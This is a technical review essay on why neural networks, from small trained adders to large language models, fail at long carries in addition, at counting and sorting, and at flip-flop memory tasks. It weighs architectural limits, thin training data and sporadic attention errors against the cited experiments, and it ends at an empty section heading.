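Price and colleagues tested multiplication networks on single digits padded with 99 zeros. One network solved 3 × 3 and 3 × 5 but failed on 2 × 1, putting a stray block of digits, mostly sixes, among the zeros. Networks trained with other seeds failed on other pairs, and averaging several networks removed the problem. But every multiplication network that Price and colleagues examined failed on long carries.

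Averaging can cancel mistakes that differ from one network to the next, but it cannot supply a computation that none of the networks performs. The errors on padded numbers therefore look more like scattered mistakes, and the failures on long carries more like a missing step. However, Price and colleagues usually ran about 15 seeds for each setup, which may be too few to show that every network fails. If one multiplication network in 18 could handle long carries, as in the addition experiment, a batch of 15 would contain no such network 42 per cent of the time.

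### Long runs of one digit

The Neural GPU results do not reveal a step the architecture could not learn. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) argue in *Transformers need glasses!* that transformers do have an architectural limit of this kind when one token repeats many times.

An attention head takes a weighted average over the text so far, with weights that add up to one, so the average of 50 identical items is the same as the average of 51. Barbero and colleagues prove that adding one more copy of the last token changes the network's final internal state less and less as the sequence grows, provided that information about position fades with distance. Computers store these values with limited precision, so beyond some length the states with and without the extra copy become identical, and the network has to give both inputs the same answer regardless of its training data.

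Rounding alone can cause this. Many language models use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, in which the largest value below 1 is about 0.996. The average of 599 ones and a single zero is about 0.998, which rounds to 1, the same result as for 600 ones.

In tests on the open model Gemma 7B, the internal states for two rows of ones that differed by a single digit were almost indistinguishable at a length of about 50. Varying the digits kept the states distinct for longer, and adding a comma after every third digit kept them apart. Barbero and colleagues also asked Google's Gemini 1.5 for the last symbol of a row of ones ending in a zero, and it began to answer "one" at about 300 symbols. A hint that the answer was not necessarily a one helped considerably, which they explain by saying that a hint can change where attention goes. But if a hint can recover the zero, the network had not irretrievably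 lost it at that length, so this failure is not a clean example of the limit they proved.

The result has little bearing on 5555555555 + 4444444448, whose runs are far shorter than 50 digits. The proof also assumes that positional information fades, but an adder needs that information to line up the columns. Testers can check whether repetition matters by trying 5274638195 + 4725361808, which has the same answer and end-to-end carry but no run of repeated digits. If a network fails on both problems, repetition is probably not the cause.

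### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel and colleagues argue that pretrained language models look only one column ahead when they add. If so, the models lack a step that detects carries from further right. They would get the first digit of 147 + 293 right, because the tens add up to 13 and produce a carry regardless of the units. But they would have to guess the first digit of 147 + 255, because the tens add up to 9 and produce a carry only if the units do.

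In general, if the next column adds up to *t* and could receive a carry of at most *c*, the rule compares ⌊*t*/10⌋ with ⌊(*t* + *c*)/10⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. If the two values are equal, the carry is certain. Otherwise, the rule picks one of them at random.

The researchers wrote five sets of 100 three-digit problems to test this. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each model got the first digit right.

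| Type of problem | Example | Is one column enough? | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens do not sum to nine | 231 + 124 | Yes | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Units carry, but the carry stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | Yes | 100 | 96 | 99 |
| Tens produce their own carry | 252 + 163 | Yes | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Tens sum to nine and the units carry | 246 + 155 | No | 77 | 68 | 94 |
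| Tens sum to nine and the units do not carry | 256 + 142 | No | 71 | 75 | 80 |

The rule correctly predicts where the errors fall, but it does not explain the error rates. A model that uses only the hundreds and tens cannot distinguish between the last two kinds of problem. Any tendency to add a carry would help on one set and hurt equally on the other, so such a model should average about 50 per cent across the two. The actual averages are 74, 72 and 87 per cent. With 200 problems, chance cannot plausibly explain differences that large, so all three models must use the units to some extent.

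The evidence on Gemma-2-9B fits a model that handles the next column reliably and the one after it poorly. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that it scored 94 per cent on the carrying set because it tends to add a carry when unsure. But a model that did so without looking at the units should have scored about 6 per cent on the other set, and Gemma-2-9B scored 80 per cent.

### What the internal evidence adds

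Baeumel and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict each digit of the answer from the model's internal state just before it wrote the first digit. In Mistral and Gemma-2, the probes identified the units digit less than 24 per cent of the time, against about 10 per cent for guessing. They did noticeably better on the tens digit. The researchers concluded that the models disregard the units at this stage.

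These probes tested for the wrong information. The first digit depends on whether the units produce a carry, not on the answer's units digit. Both 7 + 5 and 1 + 1 give a units digit of 2, but only 7 + 5 carries. A network could keep the carry and discard the digit, so a probe for the carry would be a fairer test.

An earlier version of the paper comes closer to that. Baeumel and colleagues split the probe results by problem type and found that the tens digit was harder to read when the tens summed to nine. In those problems the tens digit of the answer is 0 if the units carry and 9 if they do not, so difficulty reading it is evidence that the network represents the carry poorly.

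An intervention gives stronger evidence for the part of the rule that works. In Gemma-2-9B, researchers copied the activity of neurons associated with the tens digit from 347 + 482, where the tens carry, into 347 + 231, where they do not. Across 200 such pairs, the probability of the original first digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of a digit one higher rose by 48.8. The neurons clearly pass on a carry from the neighbouring column, but this does not rule out another route for carries from further away.

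### More numbers and longer tokens

The one-column rule should do worse when there are more numbers to add. With *k* numbers, where *k* is at most ten, the carry into a column can be anything from 0 to *k* − 1. The result is therefore uncertain whenever the column's sum ends in one of the *k* − 1 highest digits. If all digits are equally likely, the sum is equally likely to end in any digit, so a model that flips a coin in the uncertain cases gets the first digit right with probability

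1 − (*k* − 1)/20.

That is 95 per cent for two numbers and 85 per cent for four. Baeumel and colleagues assume that column sums are equally likely and get 97.4 and 87.8 per cent. They report that their predictions form a close upper bound on the accuracy of Mistral and Gemma-2 as the number of operands rises, although Gemma-2-9B scored 98.8 per cent on two numbers, which is above the bound.

But a model that looks ahead only one column can still guess the carry better than chance. The units of four random numbers produce a carry of at least 1 about 93 per cent of the time, so when the tens add up to a number ending in 9, the best guess is that the carry will add one to the hundreds. Guessing this way in every uncertain case would give about 95 per cent accuracy on four numbers. The models did considerably worse, so a short lookahead cannot fully explain why accuracy falls as more numbers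 are added. Baeumel and colleagues found a further shortfall with eight or more numbers and suspect that the models had seen few such problems in training.

Llama-3 also complicates the argument. It writes up to three digits as one token, so it has to work out all the carries in a three-digit sum at once. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 100 per cent on both sets that the other models had trouble with. There are fewer than a million pairs of three-digit numbers, so memorised answers may have helped. Even so, a transformer can evidently handle some carries that cross a column without writing out intermediate steps.

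On six-digit sums, which require two tokens, Llama-3 had the familiar difficulty with carries that pass through a digit. When a carry started in the tens and passed through the hundreds to the thousands, even the 70-billion-parameter version, almost nine times larger than the smaller one, got the thousands digit right only 48 per cent of the time. It got that digit right 67 per cent of the time when the carry came directly from the hundreds and 79 per cent when there was no carry.

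### Do larger models guess or slip?

The carrying errors of the 2025 commercial models look less like a fixed limit. Bie and colleagues found that they resembled independent slips at columns that total nine or ten, counting any incoming carry. A model that looks only one column ahead, and flips a coin whenever that column sums to nine, would also make independent errors, so independence alone does not rule out such a limit. But that model would get less than 1 per cent of random 100-digit additions right. GPT-5 stayed at roughly 70 per cent or better, so its method was not limited in that way.

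The weaker models' errors could provide a sharper test. About 19 per cent of columns in a long random addition have a total of nine or ten, including any incoming carry. In roughly half of these, the two digits alone sum to nine, and the outgoing carry depends on columns further right. In the rest, the digits sum to eight with an incoming carry or to ten without one, and a one-column lookahead always gets these right. If short lookahead causes the errors, they should occur only where the digits sum to nine, whereas general unreliability near the boundary would produce them in both groups. Bie and colleagues' main error categories combine the two groups.

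*The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that when a model makes a carry error, it still recovers the sum of the column's own digits, and its internal state lies close to the boundary between the correct digit and its neighbour. The internal states for other errors are more widely scattered. These results place the fault in the carry rather than the column sum, but they do not show whether the carry information is absent or only weak, since either could leave the state near the boundary.

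### The attention heads that move a carry

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, looked for the components that pass carries along. They used pairs of problems that differ in whether a carry reaches the first digit. In 35556 + 24447, for example, a carry starts four columns to the right of the first digit and passes through three columns that each sum to nine. The problem 35556 + 24442 has the same three columns but no carry. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent, first with the carry and then without it.

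| Distance from the first digit to the start of the carry | Mistral-7B | Llama2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 column | 99 / 98 | 91 / 98 | 99 / 99 |
| 4 columns | 30 / 80 | 48 / 44 | 81 / 37 |
| 6 columns | 20 / 67 | 17 / 12 | 50 / 32 |
| 10 columns | 18 / 23 | 1 / 0 | 25 / 27 |

At four columns, the two scores average 55, 46 and 59 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from a model that cannot detect the carry. Mistral mostly answers as if there is no carry, and Gemma as if there is one. Gemma's 81 per cent would look like a fair ability to carry across several columns if the paired problem were not also scored. These results are stronger evidence of a missing step than the three-digit tests, although mistakes unrelated to carrying also lower the scores on longer numbers.

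To find the components involved, the researchers ran a model on the problem without a carry and replaced one head's information about the critical digit with that from the problem with a carry. They then measured how much the probability of the carried answer rose. In Mistral, the most influential head for a carry from the next column raised it by 52 percentage points. For a carry from two columns away, a different head had the most influence, and it raised the probability by only about 2 points. Llama2 showed a similar drop, from about 32 points to 4.

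Wang and colleagues conclude that different heads process carries of different lengths, but their figures support a narrower claim. A few heads strongly affect carries from the next column, while the heads identified for longer carries have very little effect on their own.

Disabling the top two heads confirmed that the first group matters. On carries from the next column, accuracy fell from 99 to 35 per cent in Mistral and from 99 to 1 per cent in Gemma. Most wrong answers were what the model would have written without the carry. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. On carries from ten columns away, disabling the top heads barely changed Mistral's already poor results.

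Disabling the longer-range heads cut Gemma's accuracy on four-column carries from 81 to 50 per cent, so they may still have some function in that model. They may pass on real information about the carry, or they may only bias Gemma towards predicting one. If they only add a bias, disabling them should improve accuracy on the paired problems without a carry.

Wang and colleagues next tried to repair the models without retraining. When they increased the attention paid to the column where the carry started, Mistral's accuracy rose from 30 to 42 per cent on four-column carries, but only from 18 to 19 per cent on ten-column carries. Attention to the wrong place therefore explains some failures but not most. A fuller intervention used ordinary code to work out the true carries and adjusted the attention heads to match, which raised Mistral's accuracy on random 20-digit additions from 2 to 38 per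 cent. This improvement is evidence that carries caused many of the errors, but it doesn't show that Mistral could work out the carries itself.

### A carrying step that training added

The most direct evidence for a missing step comes from Wang and colleagues, who retrained a related model, Gemma2-2B, on a mixture of problems with long carries, similar problems without carries, and random additions. After training on carry chains of up to ten columns, the model scored 99.7 per cent on four-column carries and 91.7 per cent on ten-column ones.

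The retrained network kept its old mechanism for short carries and learned a new one for longer carries. One head, active before the equals sign, brings the digits of the first number to the matching digits of the second. Another then attends directly to the column where the carry starts. Disabling the first head reduced accuracy on four-column carries to 55 per cent, and disabling the second reduced it to 52 per cent. Accuracy on carries from one or two columns away stayed at 100 per cent in both cases. The pretrained models showed no comparable pattern, because their attention became disordered on longer carries.

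The new mechanism also had a limited range. Accuracy fell sharply on chains longer than those in training, and at 12 columns no head had a substantial effect. Like the Neural GPUs trained on 20-digit numbers, the network had learned to carry over the distances in its training data but not over arbitrary distances. Retraining did not change its architecture, so the network could learn the missing step from different data.

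## The case that failures reveal thin training data

The retraining of Gemma2-2B suggests that undersampling can cause a missing step. If thin data cause a failure, errors should cluster on problems that were rare or absent in training and disappear once those problems become common. The clearest evidence for both predictions comes from a counting task simpler than addition.

### A counting program that could not answer seven

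In their 2026 paper on readable programs, Lee and colleagues trained networks called Transformer Programs, which keep information in separate named variables instead of blending it into long lists of numbers as an ordinary transformer does. Each attention head either copies a value from one matching position or adds up the values from all matching positions, and each feed-forward step works as a lookup table. A final classifier adds up the scores that the variables give each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Early in training, the network can blend several options at each choice, but training gradually forces it to settle on one. The trained network can then be converted into Python code.

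The input to the counting task is a row of one to seven symbols drawn from a set of six. At each position, the network has to write how often the symbol there occurs in the row, so the answer for 1, 5, 1, 2 is 2, 1, 2, 1. A program with a perfect test score on this task answered six for a row of seven 4s.

Lee and colleagues used the Z3 solver to find the failure, searching one input length at a time. If the extracted program was right on an input the solver proposed, they excluded that input and searched again, up to twenty times. They treated a search that timed out as inconclusive.

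On a related counting task, the solver became too slow to rule out errors once inputs reached eight tokens. One of those tokens only marks the start of the input, so eight tokens is the shortest length that allows a count of seven. Finding a single failure can be much quicker than proving that none exists, and a tester who tried a row of identical symbols would not have needed a solver.

Such rows are rare in random data. Only 6 of the 279,936 possible rows of seven symbols repeat one symbol seven times. If all seven lengths were equally likely, a random training set of 20,000 examples, the size that Lee and colleagues requested, would have about a 6 per cent chance of including even one of these. It would include only two or three rows with a symbol that appears exactly six times.

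The researchers then tested a second network, with the same design but a different seed, on all 335,922 possible inputs. It failed on 42 of them, about one in 8,000. These were all six inputs with a count of seven and 36 of the 216 inputs with a count of six. It made no errors where the highest count was five or less. The errors therefore occurred only where training examples were scarce, as expected from undersampling.

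A kind of input can be very rare in training without causing an error. The network gave 180 correct answers on counts of six, although the two or three training examples with that count could have covered at most three of the six symbols. It had therefore probably learned to count to six for some symbols without an example. Exactly 36 inputs contain any given symbol six times, so the failures may all have involved one symbol that the network had not learned to handle.

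To test whether more examples would help, Lee and colleagues replaced 45 per cent of the training data with rows in which one symbol was very common. In about 60 per cent of these rows, every symbol was the same. They retrained the whole network with five seeds, and all five networks answered all 335,922 inputs correctly.

The repair is striking, but it doesn't show how well the networks handle high counts they have not trained on. Rows of identical symbols made up about 27 per cent of the new training data, and only 42 such rows exist, so the networks had almost certainly trained on all six rows with a count of seven. The test also had no control in which the networks trained on the same amount of extra ordinary data.

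### Was the answer "seven" undersampled or missing?

A Transformer Program takes its list of possible answers from the training data, which is why this one had no label for seven. The failure counts as a missing step, because no component could turn a count of seven into the written answer. It also counts as undersampling, because the label was missing for lack of examples, and training on examples with larger counts fixed it.

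Retraining changed how the program uses numbers it could already compute. The retrained program counts seven matching symbols at each of the seven positions, then adds those counts to get 49. Lee and colleagues found both operations in the programs from before the retraining. In the new classifier, the count of seven alone favours the answer six by about 16 points, but the total of 49 favours seven by about 90. With all other contributions included, seven wins by 67.8 to 54.4.

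An ordinary transformer would rarely fail in this way, because its fixed list of tokens usually includes every digit. It could still write a 7 even if it had learned to give that answer a very low probability. The 36 failures on counts of six are therefore better evidence for undersampling in general. The network had a label for six and used it correctly on most of the relevant inputs, and the richer data removed the remaining errors.

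A small experiment could test whether the network fails only because the label is missing from the training data or also because it has too few examples to learn from. Adding one training example with a count of seven would create the label while leaving such examples extremely rare. If the network then answered the other rows of seven correctly, the missing label was the whole problem. If it still failed, it also needed more training examples.

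### Tasks that extra examples did not cure

The same approach worked badly for sorting up to six values drawn from five symbols, a task with 19,530 possible inputs. One network turned a row of six 3s into a 1 followed by five 3s. Lee and colleagues tried several richer training sets and counted every failure for five seeds each time.

| Training data | Fewest failures in any seed | Most failures in any seed | Average |
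|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random rows | 4 | 20 | 11.0 |
| 15% rows with one very common value | 31 | 262 | 101.4 |
| 30% rows with one very common value | 16 | 579 | 229.8 |
| 45% rows with one very common value | 33 | 76 | 47.8 |
| 30% rows resembling the remaining failures | 13 | 67 | 33.6 |
| 30% of both kinds, keeping a varied set of ordinary rows | 0 | 68 | 15.0 |
| 50% of both kinds, keeping a varied set of ordinary rows | 1 | 22 | 11.6 |

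The 45 per cent mixture corrected all five rows of six identical values in every seed, but the total number of failures more than quadrupled. Lee and colleagues suspected that the repeated hard examples had displaced more varied ones, creating a new shortage in the training data. The last two mixtures were designed to avoid this, but on average they did no better than ordinary data. The one network that sorted everything correctly was the best of about 30 exploratory runs.

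In another task, the network had to list symbols in order of frequency, with ties broken by which symbol came first. Earlier failures had often involved ties, so the researchers added many more ties to the training data. The share of fully correct answers rose from 16 to 58 per cent. However, they also requested five times as much data, enlarged the network and put more ties in the test, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the added training ties.

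The programs' code shows why retraining changed one error in this task without fixing it. For the row 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct answer is 4, 3, 1. The original program output 4, 4, 1, and the retrained one output 4, 1, 1. The retrained program correctly counted two 3s, but its classifier weighted that count badly, lowering the score for 3 by 8.1 points and raising the score for 1 by 2.1. The added examples were not aimed at this error, because the row contains no ties.

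Addition improved the most, from 2.73 to 76.30 per cent of answers fully correct, but the final program still answered 31 for 19 + 22. Lee and colleagues again made several changes at once. They first adjusted how often one-digit and two-digit numbers appeared, increased the number of requested examples from 20,000 to 50,000 and let each variable take more values, which raised the score to 58.48 per cent. They then added attention heads and lookup tables and shortened the training. None of these changes tested whether the network had seen too few carries.

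Thin training data probably did not cause most of the remaining errors. These networks added numbers from 0 to 99, so only 10,000 problems were possible. More than half of the 50,000 requested examples were pairs of two-digit numbers, enough for a random draw to include roughly nine in ten of all such pairs. The researchers did not exclude training problems from the test, so most test problems had probably appeared in training, often more than once. The network still got almost a quarter of the test problems wrong.

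A likelier cause is the step that makes the programs readable, which forces the network to settle its choices instead of blending options. While one addition network could still blend, it got 90.5 per cent of answers right, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.2 per cent. Further training left the network at 56.1 per cent. In the related counting task, each position asks how many different symbols are as frequent as the one shown. All five seeds exceeded 99.8 per cent while blending was allowed, but their final scores were 32, 77, 92, 97 and 100 per cent. The data stayed the same throughout each run, so forcing the network to settle its choices must have caused the losses. Ordinary transformers never go through this process, so these failures are only weak evidence against undersampling as the cause of theirs.

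### What AdderBoard tests

The AdderBoard contest has produced many small adders, and some of their designers changed the training data. Papailiopoulos started the contest after asking two AI coding tools to train the smallest adder they could. The tools returned networks with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters, and other people soon found much smaller ones.

The contest ranks trained networks separately from those whose weights the designer sets directly. The five-parameter adder in *Infinity Machine* is of the second kind. It has a single attention layer and handles carries using the answer digits it has already written. If a trained one-layer network fails at the same task in a similar format, its architecture is probably not the cause, so it makes sense to look at its training.

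Reaching the contest's 99 per cent pass mark is little evidence that a network can handle long carries. As in Paradigm's version, a network could fail every hand-picked problem and still pass with an overall score of 99.9 per cent.

A network could also pass a test on random addition problems with quite a short carrying range. An adder that can take a carry across two columns that sum to nine, but never across three, would fail about 32 of 10,000 random problems and score roughly 99.7 per cent. One trained network on the leaderboard, with 777 parameters, scored 99.69 per cent. That score could reflect the same carrying limit or random errors on one problem in 320. Telling these apart would require a test with equal numbers of problems at each carry length.

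The leaderboard entries for eight of the 19 trained networks list a curriculum (a planned order or mixture of training problems) or targeted fine-tuning among the main tricks. Other networks reached 100 per cent, and their entries list neither. Changing the training data is therefore a common way to build a small adder, but it may not be necessary.

### MicroAdder and its carry-heavy training

The best-documented case of enrichment in the contest is the 57-parameter transformer that Zarechnev (2026) trained from random starting weights in *MicroAdder*. It has one layer and one attention head, and it reads and writes numbers starting with the units digit. It got all 10,010 contest problems right, including the hand-picked ones.

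At the start, 80 per cent of the network's training problems were heavy in carries. According to the project's code repository, which Zarechnev publishes as evindor, that share falls steadily to zero between steps 15,000 and 45,000, and training ends at step 60,000. The network thus spent the last quarter of its training without these problems and still finished with a perfect score. It may have needed them to learn to carry but not to keep the skill.

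Zarechnev calls this mixture the most important improvement to the training. With it, all three seeds of a 74-parameter version learned to add, compared with about one in ten under an earlier recipe. At the earlier rate, the chance of three successes in three runs would be about one in 1,000. But three runs are too few to show that the new recipe always works, since a recipe that succeeds only 40 per cent of the time would have about a one in 16 chance of the same result.

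The earlier recipe differed in more than its mixture of problems. It used a 75-parameter network and removed carry-heavy problems whenever the network got more than 90 per cent of individual tokens right. Accuracy then fell, the problems returned, and accuracy rose until they were removed again. Zarechnev reports that this cycle never settled when the share of carry-heavy problems was high. The fixed schedule may explain much of the difference in results, so a fair test would keep it and vary only the share of carry-heavy problems.

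The comparison is also weak evidence about thin data because 30 per cent of the problems in the earlier recipe were already carry-heavy, so neither recipe left the network short of carries. The unsuccessful networks also had a much broader problem than rare failing inputs, because they never made the sudden jump to adding correctly that the successful ones made.

A shortage of training examples is even less likely when the network writes the units digit first, because it then needs practice only with single columns that sum to nine and receive a carry. A hundred random ten-digit problems contain about 44 such columns. The carry-heavy mixture may have helped by making this step matter more early in training, when the network was still learning to add single columns. A shortage of long carries is more plausible when a network writes from the left, like the two-layer networks that Quirke and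 colleagues trained with extra examples of long carries.

### Letting the network choose its own examples

Zarechnev decided in advance that carries were the difficulty. Vejendla (2025), in *Teaching by Failure*, let the network's own mistakes determine the extra examples. The method starts with a 12-layer transformer trained on 10,000 additions of numbers with up to three digits, and then repeats four steps for five rounds:

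1. Generate 50,000 new problems, allowing longer numbers in later rounds.
2. Run the network on them and check each answer with ordinary code.
3. Pair each failed problem with its correct answer and discard those that closely resemble existing examples.
4. Add the rest to the training data and train the network further on the combined set.

Vejendla compared this with leaving the data unchanged and with adding random problems. The first column of scores below shows percentage accuracy on number lengths from the original training data. The second summarises accuracy on longer numbers, where higher is better.

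| Training method | Original lengths | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 98.2 | 0.02 |
| Random problems added | 97.5 | 0.09 |
| The network's own failures added | 99.4 | 0.61 |
| Original data, with small disturbances to the inputs | 99.5 | 0.03 |
| Original data, with a different way of handling position | 98.8 | 0.45 |

Adding failed problems to the training data worked far better than adding random ones, as expected if the failures came from undersampling and random problems mostly repeat what the network already knows. But most of the gain is on longer numbers, and the method trained the network on longer numbers as well as on harder carries. The network could have failed on a seven-digit problem because it couldn't carry or because it had never seen a seven-digit number. Changing how the network handles position brought much of the same improvement with no new data.

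The scores on problems of the original lengths avoid this confusion. Adding failures to the training data cut the error rate on these problems from 1.8 to 0.6 per cent, while adding random problems did not reduce it. But slightly perturbing the network's internal representation of each input during training cut the rate to 0.5 per cent without any new problems. The original examples were evidently enough to learn from, so a shortage of examples cannot fully explain the original errors.

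Vejendla also sorted the addition failures by type. In the first round, 65 per cent involved a single carry and 20 per cent involved several. In the second, the shares were 25 and 55 per cent. By the fourth, they had fallen to 5 and 15 per cent, and most failures were answers of the wrong length or other mistakes such as wrong digits. We would expect this order if the network learned each kind of carry as it received examples. But these are shares of all failures, and the problems grew longer from round to round, so the share of carry errors could have fallen because other errors became more common.

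### Rare patterns that random training covered

If rarity alone caused errors, networks trained on random numbers should do worst on the patterns that random sampling produces least often. Zhao and colleagues built three structured test sets that can test this prediction. Their networks trained on random numbers from 0 to 999 and wrote the answers with the units digit first. The table gives accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, how many such problems a million random ones would contain.

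| Test set | Two numbers | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible carry from every column | 99.99 (131,000) | 99.48 (5,700) | 95.17 (107) |
| Same hundreds and tens digits in every number | 99.98 (9,000) | 99.15 (90) | 97.07 (0.9) |
| Sum within two of a multiple of 1,000 | 98.03 (5,000) | 97.22 (5,000) | 95.25 (5,000) |

The results for problems with the largest carries fit undersampling well. As the number of operands rises from two to four, these problems become more than a thousand times rarer, and accuracy on them drops by almost five points. But sums near a multiple of 1,000 stay just as common, because the last three digits of a random sum are equally likely to be anything from 000 to 999. Accuracy on those sums also falls, by nearly three points, so adding more numbers is evidently harder for some reason besides rarity.

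The four-number results are even harder to explain by rarity. The network did better on numbers that share their first two digits than on sums near a multiple of 1,000, even though such sums are more than 5,000 times as common in random data. A problem such as 314 + 316 + 311 + 319 looks unusual but uses the same column sums as any other. When a sum is near a multiple of 1,000, one wrong carry can change several digits. The network probably fails when its training data has too few examples of the steps a problem requires, and an unusual-looking problem may require only common steps.

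These scores are all fairly high, and some of the errors may not reflect what the networks had learned. By default, Zhao and colleagues sampled each digit of the network's answer with some randomness, so the answer could occasionally include a digit to which the network gave a lower probability. They also selected networks that scored above 97 per cent on ordinary problems, so a score of 95 per cent on a structured set need not mean a large drop.

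Training on random problems failed much more clearly when Zhao and colleagues taught a network to sort four numbers. With numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 9,999, the network reached a perfect score on random tests. But it got fewer than 10 per cent of problems right when the four numbers had one, two, three and four digits, as in 15, 4, 5303, 920. About nine in ten numbers in that range have four digits, and a training set of 100,000 random problems would contain only about two with all four lengths. The network also levelled off at around 70 per cent when the numbers shared their first three digits and differed only in the last.

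The researchers then built a training set with equal shares of three-digit and four-digit numbers and many more numbers with the same leading digits. A network trained on this set learned to compare both lengths and digits, and its final error rate on problems of the same kind was 1.7 per cent. The result supports undersampling as the explanation for the original failure, but the new set left out one-digit and two-digit numbers, so it did not directly test a fix for that failure.

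Some errors persisted with the balanced data. The network sometimes swapped digits between two similar numbers, for example turning 6589 and 6682 into 6582 and 6689. It made errors of this general kind on 6.63 per cent of problems where comparing the second digits gave the opposite order to comparing the last digits, as in this example, and on 3.61 per cent of problems where both comparisons gave the same order. The training data contained many numbers with the same leading digits, so a simple shortage of close numbers does not explain these errors.

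## The case that some errors are scattered and have no single cause

Zhao and colleagues' sorting network still swapped digits between similar numbers after they balanced its training data, although it sorted most lists of similar numbers correctly. Errors like these suggest that a network can learn the step it needs and still occasionally misapply it. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for this view, using a task much simpler than sorting or addition.

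### Remembering one bit

The flip-flop task is named after the electronic circuit that stores a single bit. The input is a string of instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. "Write" stores the bit that follows it, "ignore" leaves the stored bit alone, and after "read" the network must output the stored bit. For the input "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the correct output is 0.

Carrying in addition has the same structure. A column that creates a carry writes a 1, a column that stops one writes a 0, and a column whose digits sum to nine is an ignore. The carry into any column is the bit from the nearest write to its right, so a long carry chain is a long run of ignores.

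Liu and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 256 instructions. The first was always a write, the last was always a read, and each of the others was an ignore with probability 0.8 or a write or read with probability 0.1 each. They then tested the networks on ordinary strings and on two structured sets, each with about 350,000 reads. In the sparse set, 98 per cent of instructions were ignores, so the stored bit was often far back. In the dense set, only 10 per cent were ignores, so writes and reads followed each other closely.

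The standard network had six layers and 19 million parameters. It made no errors on 26,508 reads from ordinary strings but made some on both structured sets. The error rate varied widely between seeds and even between points in the same training run, and the errors were not concentrated at one distance between write and read. Liu and colleagues named these errors attention glitches.

An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory, made no errors on either set in any of 100 runs. It had only 133,000 parameters and trained on a twentieth as many strings.

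### What reduced the errors

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers in search of a cure.

| Change | Effect on errors |
|---|---|
| More or fewer layers, attention heads and internal dimensions | No consistent effect |
| Three or ten times as much ordinary training | Fewer on sparse strings, more on dense ones |
| Randomly blanking half of each token's internal representation during training | About a hundredfold fewer on sparse strings |
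| Rewarding attention that concentrates on few positions | About tenfold fewer |
| Fixed instead of learned position codes | Fewer on dense strings, no clear benefit on sparse ones |
| Training on an equal mix of ordinary, sparse and dense strings | By far the largest reduction, with no errors found in 6 of 25 networks |

The success of mixed training suggests that most of the errors arose because the standard training data had too few reads that came long after the last write. A standard run used 160,000 strings with about 4.2 million reads. I estimate from the probabilities that only about 80 of those reads came 100 or more instructions after the last write, compared with more than a quarter of the reads in the sparse set.

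But a shortage of examples can't be the whole cause. The LSTM's shorter training would have included only about four such reads, yet it made no errors. Of the 25 transformers with mixed training, 19 made at least one error, even though sparse and dense strings each made up a third of their data. These remaining errors are the best evidence in the study for a step that sometimes fails. The networks were large enough for the task, since Liu and colleagues prove that two layers with one attention head each can solve it.

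### Why attention can pick the wrong position

One possible cause is dilution. An attention head computes its weights from a score for each position. If all scores lie between −*s* and *s*, the weight on any single position out of *T* is at most

1 / (1 + (*T* − 1)e^(−2*s*)).

With *s* = 3, the head can put up to 89 per cent of its weight on the right position out of 50, but only 44 per cent out of 512. The network can avoid this drop by filtering out the ignored bits, so that only the writes compete for weight. But a dense string has about 115 writes, compared with about 26 in an ordinary one, so Liu and colleagues suggest dilution as a possible cause of the errors on dense strings.

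Sharper attention can also fail by concentrating on the wrong position. The head has to score writes above other instructions and later writes above earlier ones. Liu and colleagues analysed a one-layer network that marks each position with a steadily rising number. Its attention scores contain a term proportional to the product of the current position and the position being scored, and in a long enough string this term outweighs everything else. If its coefficient is positive, the head attends to the latest instruction even when that is an ignore. If it is negative, the head attends to an old write instead of a recent one. The coefficient must therefore be exactly zero for the head to work at every length.

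The researchers saw this kind of drift in a one-layer network that they trained on strings of 500 symbols and tested on one of more than 800 that contained only two writes. Early in the string, attention went to the latest write, but by the end it went almost entirely to recent symbols that stored nothing.

*Unique Hard Attention* (2025) makes the stronger argument that flip-flop errors occur because ordinary attention, computed at fixed precision, cannot locate the most recent write at all. The two-layer construction of Liu and colleagues appears to avoid this limit by giving later positions higher scores and using weights that grow with the length of the string. The limit may therefore matter for very long strings, but it doesn't explain why networks fail at 256 instructions.

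### Attention designs that solved the task

Small transformers that encode position the way most language models do still make flip-flop errors, but some newer attention designs avoid all or nearly all of them without training on sparse or dense strings. In *TRA*, Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) attribute the errors to ordinary attention handling content and position separately. Their design first discards every position whose content scores below a threshold, then measures distance by counting only the positions that remain. The latest write is then always the nearest, however many ignores follow it.

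They tested four-layer networks with several ways of encoding position. The table shows the percentage of strings in which every read was correct, averaged over four seeds.

| Position method | Ordinary | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.15 | 99.97 |
| A learned code for each position | 100 | 27.4 | 90.6 |
| RoPE, the usual method in language models | 100 | 100 | 72.8 |
| TRA | 100 | 100 | 100 |

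The scoring is harsh on dense strings because each contains about 115 reads. A network that got 94.5 per cent of reads right, with independent errors, would also score about 0.15 per cent. Even so, the errors follow a clear pattern. Networks without position codes failed when there were many writes to choose from, and networks with RoPE failed when the last write was far back. An overall error rate would hide this difference and make both kinds of failure look sporadic.

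*PaTH Attention* (2025) reached a similar result with one-layer networks by making the position code depend on the tokens between two positions. Errors on sparse strings fell from 40.3 per cent with RoPE to 0.0001 per cent. But the RoPE network probably lacked a reliable way of finding the last write, since its error rate on sparse strings was not far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and it also got 6.9 per cent of reads wrong on ordinary strings. Its errors are therefore weak evidence about occasional errors in networks that usually find the last write.

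### Single wrong digits in 100-digit sums

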